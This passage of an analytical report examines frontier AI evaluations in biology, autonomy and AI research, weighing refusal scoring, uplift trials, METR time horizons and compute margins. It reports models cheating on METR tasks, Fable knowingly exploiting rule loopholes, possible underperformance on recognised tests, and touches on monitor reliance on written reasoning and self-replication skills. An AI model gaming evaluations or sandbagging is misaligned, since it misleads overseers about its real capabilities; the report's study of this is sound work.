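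Scores also rose and fell among earlier flagships, from 56.2% for GPT-5.2 to 57.2% for GPT-5.4 and 53.2% for the GPT-5.5 checkpoint. With 96 questions, the sampling error on the difference between two models' scores would be about 14 points either way if their answers were unrelated. The error is probably smaller because models tend to miss the same questions, but these scores are still poor evidence that Astra has less biology knowledge than Sol.

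SecureBio gives much narrower margins, such as 0.3 points for GPT-5.5's virology score. They seem to measure how much the score varies when the same model answers the same questions again. They do not cover how much the score would change with a different set of virology questions, which matters more for judging what the model knows about virology.

Tests in which the model carries out a task show somewhat more movement. In one, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper describing it. SecureBio's report on Astra found that a helpful-only version of the model recovered 83% of the original tools' performance on average, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. The earlier report on Sol gave that model's average as 82%, so comparing the two reports' headline figures would miss the 14-point gain. Astra was also the first model SecureBio tested that could generate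 workable protein designs within the time and computing limits of another task.

### What a refusal hides

Because a refusal earns nothing in a raw score, OpenAI also reports a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refusal as correct and gives an upper bound on capability. SecureBio drops the refused questions and calculates accuracy on the rest. If a model answers a share c of all questions correctly and refuses a share r, the three scores are:

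raw = c, refusal-adjusted = c + r, refusal-corrected = c / (1 − r)

Astra answered 38 of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions correctly, a raw score of 63.3%. OpenAI's adjusted score is 90.0%, or 54 of 60, which means OpenAI counted 16 refused questions as correct. SecureBio's method would exclude those questions, giving 38 of 44, or 86%.

The adjusted score counts refusals as correct, so it can rise without any gain in knowledge. Suppose a model would answer 75% of questions correctly but refuses 2% of them at random. Its adjusted score is 75.5%. If its successor knows as much but refuses 29%, the adjusted score rises to 82%, which is above OpenAI's threshold for the tacit-knowledge test, while the raw score falls from 73.5% to 53%. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the tests for High, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly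 to safety training.

The results of a later model, GPT-Rosalind-6, can be used to check how far off the two scores were. OpenAI released this model for biology and drug development on October 30 to organisations it had approved. According to Infobae, it has the same weights (learned parameters) as Astra, with no further training. It refused 9.4% of the tacit-knowledge questions, against 29.2% for Astra, and scored 78.3% raw and 85.0% adjusted.

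That is 47 questions correct, or 51 if refusals count as correct. If the model's other answers stayed the same, it answered 12 of the 16 questions that Astra had refused and got 9 of them right. Astra's raw score was therefore at least 15 points too low, and its adjusted score at least 5 points too high. If the model would also get three of the remaining four right, its score would be 50 of 60, or 83%. With so few questions, that score is consistent with a true rate from 72% to 91%. So even with most of the refusals removed, the test cannot establish whether the model is above or below the 80% threshold.

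Leaving out refused questions causes a different problem, because models do not refuse at random. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, and GPT-5.4 refused 35%. Both outscored GPT-5.5 on the remaining questions, but those questions may have been easier.

Refusals can also be hard to identify. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a set of protein-design tasks, the model often replied that it could not help, suggested a harmless alternative, and then produced work that met many of the original criteria. Counting those answers as failures would understate what a user could get from the model.

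A helpful-only model avoids most of these difficulties. OpenAI used one for its tests of Critical capability, where refusals would otherwise be common.

### Tests of biological design

OpenAI's tests for Critical measure whether a model can predict how biological molecules, viruses and their hosts will behave. Reliable predictions would reduce the trial and error in designing something new. Scientific partners supplied the laboratory data for all four tests, most of it unpublished, so the model cannot look up the results. The table gives the better score where OpenAI tested both the ordinary and the helpful-only versions of Astra.

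| What the model predicts | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How readily viral proteins enter the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | Not reported | 12.58 |

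Only the second test shows a clear gain. Two more gains of that size would bring a model to the threshold. However, the helpful-only Astra scored only 0.35, so half of the gain may come from variation between versions. The thresholds are also provisional. OpenAI based the last three on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says each is difficult to set.

Astra did worse than Sol on two older tests that OpenAI is retiring. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra zero at identifying which designed proteins bind to a target, and Sol scored 13.7% and Astra 11.3% at designing DNA sequences. Neither difference is good evidence of lost ability. In the first test, some unfinished versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test environment that each question had exactly one right answer. The second test graded designs against another AI model's predictions, so reproducing that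 model's mistakes could raise a score.

Scores on useful biological work rose much more. From GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI had trained from GPT-5.5, to its replacement, GPT-Rosalind-6, scores rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in analysing genomic data, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks that working scientists contributed. The odds of success rose by factors of 2.4, 3.0 and 2.0 respectively. These are OpenAI's own results at the largest reasoning budget it tried, and they span two generations of the underlying model.

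OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* also reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test. Such design can succeed while prediction scores stay flat, because a designer can propose many candidates and keep the best, whereas a prediction test grades every guess. The flat scores are therefore better evidence about prediction than about what a skilled team could design with the model.

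### Disagreement over GPT-6.2 Astra

Whether GPT-6.2 Astra's scores rose or fell depends on who tested it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's scores fell slightly on the tests for its High threshold and rose slightly overall on those for its Critical threshold. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements. SecureBio found a mix of better and worse results, and two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

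These findings can all be correct if the testers used different tasks. The tests for High had little room left to show a gain, and OpenAI also changed the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, which can move scores in either direction. Models in general may also underperform on tests they recognise. The model clearly improved in other scientific work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored nine points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of scientific work done through a computer terminal.

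OpenAI again rated the model High and not Critical, but it has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology.

### Anthropic's text-based trials

A model can outscore every virologist on written questions and still be of little use to a novice, who may not know what to ask or which answers to trust. An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people with a task. In Anthropic's text-based trials, one group of participants wrote a plan for obtaining a biological weapon using only the internet, and other groups could also use a Claude model without safeguards. Graders scored the plans, and the trials involved no laboratory work.

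In the May 2025 trial, Anthropic reported that the control group scored 25% on average and people using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Three months earlier, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been about 2.1 times. Anthropic had estimated that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the added risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk.

The rise from 2.1 to 2.53 is between a Sonnet model and an Opus model, which belongs to a larger tier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's direct successor, Claude Sonnet 4, had a lower uplift of 1.70. The newer Sonnet was probably not less helpful. The two trials had different participants and control groups, and an uplift ratio is very sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group in May had averaged 20% instead of 25%, Sonnet 4's ratio would also have been 2.1.

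Anthropic gave margins of ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these are 95% intervals, the true uplift for Opus 4 could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 times. If they are standard deviations in groups of ten, the range is about 1.8 to 3.6. Both ranges include Claude 3.7 Sonnet's earlier result of 2.1 and extend past the 2.8 threshold. The trial was good evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it could not show that the uplift was safely below the threshold or greater than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

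A trial needs far more people to detect a difference between two models than to detect that one model helps. Suppose participants' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the control group averages 25%. An increase in uplift from 2.1 to 2.53 times is then about 11 points. A trial with ten people per model would detect that difference about one time in five, and it would take about 55 people per model to raise the chance to 80%. With ten people per model, the difference would have to be about 25 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which corresponds to an increase in uplift from 2 to 3 times.

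### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in a physical laboratory, where 153 novices attempted a sequence of practical tasks in synthetic biology. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Earlier hands-on studies had at most about ten participants or lasted only a short time. The researchers registered their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

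Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6%). This result is consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it.

The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

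This was the largest public trial of its kind, and it found no sign that mid-2025 models let novices carry out the whole sequence. That makes it stronger evidence about practical danger than any of the question tests. But so few people finished in either group that the trial could reliably have detected only an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22% or more. Reliably detecting a doubling would have required about 320 people in each group.

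A trial comparing two successive models would need even more people. If novices completed the sequence 6.6% of the time with the old model and 10% with the new one, researchers would need about 1,000 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Measuring success on each task, or how far each person got, would reduce that number considerably, much as counting steps does on a cyber range.

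Such trials are also slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published, in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Researchers could run a trial every year or two to see whether a generation of models helps novices, but they could not run one between releases two or three months apart.

### Classifying models without proof

Neither kind of evidence could settle whether a model had reached the threshold, so developers began to apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic was the first, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons, though it did not claim to have shown this. Sonnet 4, which had a lower uplift of 1.70, was released the same day without those safeguards.

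In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on June 18, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level and did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological incident before choosing safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. A month later, ChatGPT agent became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology.

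OpenAI classified GPT-5 the same way in August, for the same reason. The company said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to a copy of its wording kept by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents. More than a year later, the classification of GPT-6 Astra was still precautionary, and OpenAI wrote that laboratory trials might change it.

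OpenAI's flagship models have all had the same biology rating since the summer of 2025. The rating can't show a jump between them unless one reaches Critical. Astra was below every threshold on the tests for Critical.

Anthropic's current policy sets separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2). Concern about help with known weapons led to the safeguards on Opus 4. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic had revised its threshold for novel weapons a month earlier, so this finding is hard to compare with its conclusions about previous models.

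## Autonomy and AI research tests

A time horizon has no maximum, so in principle it can measure jumps after percentage scores have reached their ceiling, but it stopped doing so in early 2026, when METR ran short of tasks that the best models could not complete. Developers' own tests of AI research still show large jumps, but these tests are harder for outsiders to check.

### From task results to a time horizon

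METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software and research, which take a skilled human anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, it then assumes that the chance of success p falls with the length of the task t:

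p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the model's time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The same formula gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 completes about 70% of half-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 12 minutes.

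The formula also gives the odds of success on a task as (h/t)^β, so doubling the horizon multiplies the odds on every task by 2^β. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly one hour, imply a slope β of about 0.6, so doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Ratios between time horizons therefore look larger than the odds ratios for hacking and biology, even when the gain in success on a given task is the same.

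### Jumps between models in 2025

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives time horizons on the current task suite for some models, but only on the older 170-task suite for others. The table's last column combines METR's intervals for each pair of models into an interval for the ratio of their horizons, treating the two errors as independent.

| Older and newer model | Suite | Older, minutes | Newer, minutes | Ratio | 95% interval |
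|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and GPT-5 | Current | 121 | 214 | 1.8 | 0.7 to 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 | Current | 101 | 320 | 3.2 | 1.3 to 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | Older | 86 | 114 | 1.3 | 0.5 to 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 | Older | 114 | 289 | 2.5 | 0.6 to 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 | Older | 56 | 75 | 1.3 | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 | Older | 75 | 122 | 1.6 | 0.6 to 4.2 |
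| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Older | 138 | 173 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 3.7 |

Only the interval for the change from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 excludes a ratio of 1, and that comparison skips Opus 4.1. The intervals are probably too wide, because both models in a pair attempted the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain many tasks that suit AI, both horizons rise and the ratio changes little. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so its published intervals do not account for this shared effect.

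Neither of the two jumps on the current suite stands out from the trend. METR estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, they would grow 1.8-fold in the four months between o3 and GPT-5, matching METR's measurement, and about 2.6-fold in the six months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5.

In OpenAI's tests, the odds of success on capture-the-flag tasks rose by a factor of 8.6 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while METR's time horizon (last row) rose by a quarter. The interval allows for a larger gain, but METR's result is closer to Irregular's finding of no improvement in hacking than to OpenAI's.

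Changing the task suite can shift a model's estimated time horizon about as much as a new model can. When METR replaced its older suite, its estimate rose 55% for GPT-5 and fell 57% for a late-2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times o3's on the older tasks and 1.8 times on the newer ones.

### Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and the edge of the suite

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of strong models. The correction cut recent values by up to 20%, so horizons published before and after it are not directly comparable. The 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, which dates from after the correction, is 2.2 times the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which dates from before it. If the correction lowered the Opus 4.5 value by the full 20%, the ratio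 is 2.8.

Even that range is much too narrow. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended.

Four tasks had a large effect on Opus 4.6's estimated horizon. Without the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, METR estimates the horizon at 7 hours 11 minutes, and the ratio to Opus 4.5's falls to between 1.3 and 1.7, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon stays about the same. Nearly all of the difference comes from four tasks in RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems. Opus 4.5 solved them in 25% of attempts on average, and Opus 4.6 in more than 95%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained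 on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate. These scores may be better evidence about AI research than the overall horizon, because they show a sharp rise on that kind of work, though on only four tasks.

Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better results, because the software could fit a steeper curve. Task lengths are another source of error, since METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The longest estimates are likely to be too long, which would inflate the strongest models' horizons most and exaggerate the jumps to them. METR's rough correction lowers frontier horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out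 any reduction from zero to 60%.

By the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. METR then estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a news report. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The estimate puts Mythos Preview's horizon at no less than 1.3 times that of Opus 4.6. If horizons doubled every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024, they would grow 1.6-fold in the 61 days between the two models. The result is therefore consistent with a model on trend or far above it, so METR's horizons cannot show whether the jump in exploit development came with a similar jump in autonomy.

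### How cheating broke the measurement

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports three estimates from the same test:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's time horizon | Ratio to GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | About 2 |
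| Discard them | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | About 12 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | More than 45 |

The ratios use a horizon of about six hours for GPT-5.2, which is half that of Opus 4.6, and leave out the models in between. Under METR's usual rule, Sol was no better than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released almost five months earlier.

Counting cheating as failure gives a lower bound on capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting it as success gives an upper bound, much as OpenAI's refusal-adjusted scores do in biology. Discarding the attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks, where METR most needed evidence. METR considered none of the three numbers robust, but still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work and could not fully automate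 AI research. It must have relied on evidence other than the horizon for that judgement.

Critics had doubted the measure even when it worked. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that software scores every task automatically, that few tasks penalize mistakes, and that METR's human times come from a small and unrepresentative group of people. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is too low a bar and that the suite can still measure progress at 80% or 95%. Unrealistic tasks distort the ratio between two models' horizons less than the horizons themselves, because both models face the same tasks. They would still distort the ratio if newer models improved mainly on tasks with a clear right answer. Marcus is right that the suite can still measure progress at higher success rates, but the 80% horizon is also sensitive to METR's choice of curve, and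 reasonable alternatives double it for Opus 4.6.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, that it may skip some releases or take a while to measure them. For GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI measured a different kind of horizon, the length of competition mathematics problem that a model can solve half the time without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, a ratio of 8.6. AISI cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Such an increase matters more for whether people can supervise a model than for how much work it can do alone, because monitors often rely on written reasoning. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

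### The skills for self-replication

No model scored above the threshold in the early tests of autonomous replication that Anthropic ran under its first policy. UK AISI has since tested the separate skills that a model would need to copy itself and keep running without human help. Success rates on those tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, so the odds of success rose at least 28-fold.

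Spread evenly over the two years, that is a factor of about 1.5 every three months, but the two end points do not show whether the gain came from one large jump or from smaller ones across several releases. As with long attacks, models complete the whole task less often than they complete each part. If self-replication required five skills in a row, raising the success rate on each from 60% to 90% would raise the chance of completing all five from about 8% to 59%. The most dangerous part of the rise may therefore come after the individual scores already look high.

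### Speeding up the training of a small model

Anthropic's longest series of AI research scores comes from its own test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. The company reports a speed-up of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 came in between, so if the 17-fold gain were spread evenly over the four steps, each new model would have roughly doubled its predecessor's speed-up.

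OpenAI runs a similar test based on NanoGPT, a small public language-model project, but scores it by the share of the original training time that the tested model removes. A speed-up of s therefore scores 1 − 1/s, and a score of 100% would mean that training took no time. The best human solution, which OpenAI puts at 72.38%, corresponds to a speed-up of 3.6x. On this scale, speed-ups of 3x and 52x would score 67% and 98%, so Anthropic's 17-fold rise would appear as a rise of 31 percentage points.

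The two companies' results are still not comparable. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes Anthropic's test as running on an ordinary processor and OpenAI's as using a single graphics processor for less than a day. The starting program matters even more, because any competent engineer can easily speed up a slow one.

METR tested AI models on a program that was already fast, which removed the easy gains. Volunteers have competed since May 2024 to train a NanoGPT model as quickly as possible, and have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR gave six AI models a record-holding program from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates, with great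 uncertainty, that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement.

The gain rose from nothing with Opus 4.1 to 1.5% with Opus 4.8, in a test of much the same skill as the one in which Anthropic's models went from 3x to 52x. The gains are small partly because 77 earlier records had already used up the obvious ideas. The contrast suggests that much of Anthropic's rise came from models becoming good at applying known improvements, which is useful but is weaker evidence that they can find new ones. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal.

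METR (2026) gives further reasons for caution with NanoGPT results. A model's training data may include the relevant ideas, in public code or research papers. Techniques that help a model with 124 million parameters may not help one a thousand times larger. Pretraining is also only one part of AI research, and nobody knows how a gain in one part affects the speed of the whole.

An outside test on image recognition showed a clearer difference between models. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to improve on the fastest known training program, while Anthropic's Fable cut its time from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, some knowingly, and people had to regrade its work to identify the real gain.

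| Test | Older model | Newer model | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, speed-up | Opus 4: about 3x | Mythos Preview: about 52x | Anthropic |
| NanoGPT, gain on a recent record | Opus 4.1: none | Opus 4.8: about 1.5% | METR |
| NanoGPT, gain on a recent record | GPT-5: none | GPT-5.5: about 1% | METR |
| Image recognition, time saved on the record | Opus 4.8: none | Fable: about 8% | Outside researchers |

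Every row in the table skips at least one version or compares different tiers.

### OpenAI's first High rating for self-improvement

OpenAI replaced its older tests of AI self-improvement when it released GPT-5.6 Sol, because some were close to saturation and others contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions. The new suite has five parts, in which models debug failed experiments, write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own chips, speed up NanoGPT training, improve an existing model through further training, and compete in 72 machine-learning contests.

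The debugging test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that took its researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41. If each bug counts as one independent trial, that score is consistent with a true rate from 63% to 88%. OpenAI called this a meaningful improvement over Sol but still below its indicative threshold for High. Astra also beat Sol on NanoGPT. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra below High, as it had every GPT-5.6 model.

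OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined High capability as having an effect comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. No test score corresponds directly to that definition, so OpenAI has to judge from the five tests together whether a model meets it. Outsiders cannot repeat the debugging or chip tests, which rely on OpenAI's private research and hardware.

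GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High tier for AI self-improvement 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) confirms that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying externally at that level, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had reached it earlier.

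GPT-6 Astra was tested on the same suite, so the comparison with it is fairer than most. According to Mowshowitz, who quotes the card at length, it treats debugging and chip programming as tests for an initial stage and the other three as tests for a second. He called the rise on NanoGPT "a huge jump" and saw it as a sign of how fast AI goes from slightly helpful to very helpful once it is good enough at a task. Some other scores fell, and he wished OpenAI had explained why. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index put GPT-6.2 Sol only slightly behind GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one of the two received the rating.

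A large rise on NanoGPT is open to METR's objections, mainly that the solutions are public and a newer model may have read more of them. But the scoring tends to understate gains. Moving from 80% to 90% doubles the speed of training, while moving from 20% to 30% raises it by only a seventh. The rating is probably better evidence that the amount OpenAI's researchers can delegate has changed than of how much it has changed.

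### Whether research at Anthropic has doubled in pace

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, much of it plausibly due to automation. METR worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026 to assess how close it was to that threshold, with access to data on training, unreleased models and interviews with staff.

METR estimated on November 5 that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use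 of AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. If both central estimates are right, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Anthropic earlier gave lower estimates of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because METR included unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would fit a single step up at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, that the company had already crossed its threshold.

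Cotra may be right, but both of METR's intervals include values well below 2. METR also notes that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic's trend might partly reflect its catching up with OpenAI. The index is also limited to tasks that are easy to verify. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's horizons had predicted. Although this evidence is about another company, it is a reason to expect progress in actual research to lag behind progress on an index.

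Anthropic's employees thought the effect was much larger, and in informal polls some estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Staff told METR that AI still advanced research mainly by assisting people and seldom by working fully autonomously.

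Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR wrote that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

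## Whether the margins would have absorbed the jumps

A safety margin has to cover the largest jump, so the table shows the largest change on any test in each case. These changes overstate typical progress.

| Older and newer model | Time between releases | Test | Change | Odds ratio | Known distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June and October 2024 | 124 days | General reasoning | 29% to 47%, 18 points | 2.2 | About half the gain came from one of six groups of tasks |
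| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | About eight months | Hard hacking challenges | 6 to 11 of 12, 42 points | 11 | Better tools; the ratio is 3 without two solutions that used shortcuts |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 days | Professional CTF tasks | 27% to 76%, 49 points | 8.6 | Three releases in between; several context windows; public tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 61 days | Firefox exploits without the two main bugs | 7.6% to 85.2%, 78 points | 70 | Anthropic's own test; partial control counts |
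| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 56 days | SRE-Bench, four attempts | 68.7% to 99.2%, 31 points | 59 | Close to the maximum; only 19 programs; an updated Sol in between |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Two to three months | World-Class Bio | 53.2% to 67.6%, 14 points | 1.8 | The older score comes from an unfinished version |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 73 days | METR's 50% time horizon | 5.3 to 12 hours | 2.2 to 2.8 in length | Interval of 5 to 66 hours for the newer model |

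The 56 days run from Sol's general release on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's partners had received it 13 days earlier.

Nearly every pair also has a test on which the newer model gained little. Irregular found no improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and on CyberGym the odds of success only about doubled from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Most of the largest jumps in hacking scores come from all-or-nothing tests. In several cases the tools or the version tested changed along with the model.

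The cases differ most in size. In biology, and between the two Sonnets of 2024, the odds of success at most roughly doubled. The increase in time horizon corresponds to a rise in the odds of success on a given task by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.9, which is smaller than the time-horizon ratio suggests. From late 2025, the odds of success on some hacking tests rose by factors of 8.6 to 70, while the time between releases fell from 104 days to about 60.

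### Compute margins

OpenAI once planned to test its models at every 2x increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every 4x and Google at every 6x. Each company dropped its rule before its largest jump in scores, so the question is whether the rules would have worked if they had stayed in force.

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms contribute a further factor of three to six, roughly as Epoch AI has estimated, effective compute grows by a factor g of 15 to 30 a year. At that rate, it grows by a factor m in 12 × ln(m)/ln(g) months.

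| Increase in effective compute | Months | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.4 to 3.1 | 74 to 93 |
| 4x | 4.9 to 6.1 | 149 to 187 |
| 6x | 6.3 to 7.9 | 192 to 242 |

On this trend, effective compute would have grown 2.2x to 2.6x in the 104 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 1.6x to 1.8x between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and 1.5x to 1.7x between Sol and Astra. OpenAI's old rule would have required a new test only in the first case, and Anthropic's 4x rule in none of them.

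By this measure, growth of 1.6x to 1.8x uses only a quarter to a third of the 6x margin on a logarithmic scale. But Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, the step between the two models equals about nine months of ordinary progress. At 15x to 30x a year, effective compute grows 8x to 13x in nine months, which exceeds the whole margin before any allowance for measurement error or better elicitation.

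The estimate is imprecise because Epoch AI's 90% interval for Mythos Preview's lead was 3 to 13 months, equivalent to growth of anywhere from 3x to 70x. It also depends on the assumed growth rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that additions of new AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. That figure covers the whole industry, not any one training run, but if training compute grew only that fast, the nine months would correspond to 4.5x to 7.6x, a range that includes the 6x margin.

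These conversions are only indicative, for two more basic reasons. Developers do not publish the effective compute of their models, so outsiders cannot tell how far Mythos Preview's training departed from the trend. A single release can also exceed the average rate of progress, as Mythos Preview did in hacking. Claude Fable 5.2 did the same in general ability. Bogaart and colleagues report its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 174, more than the trend before Astra would have predicted.

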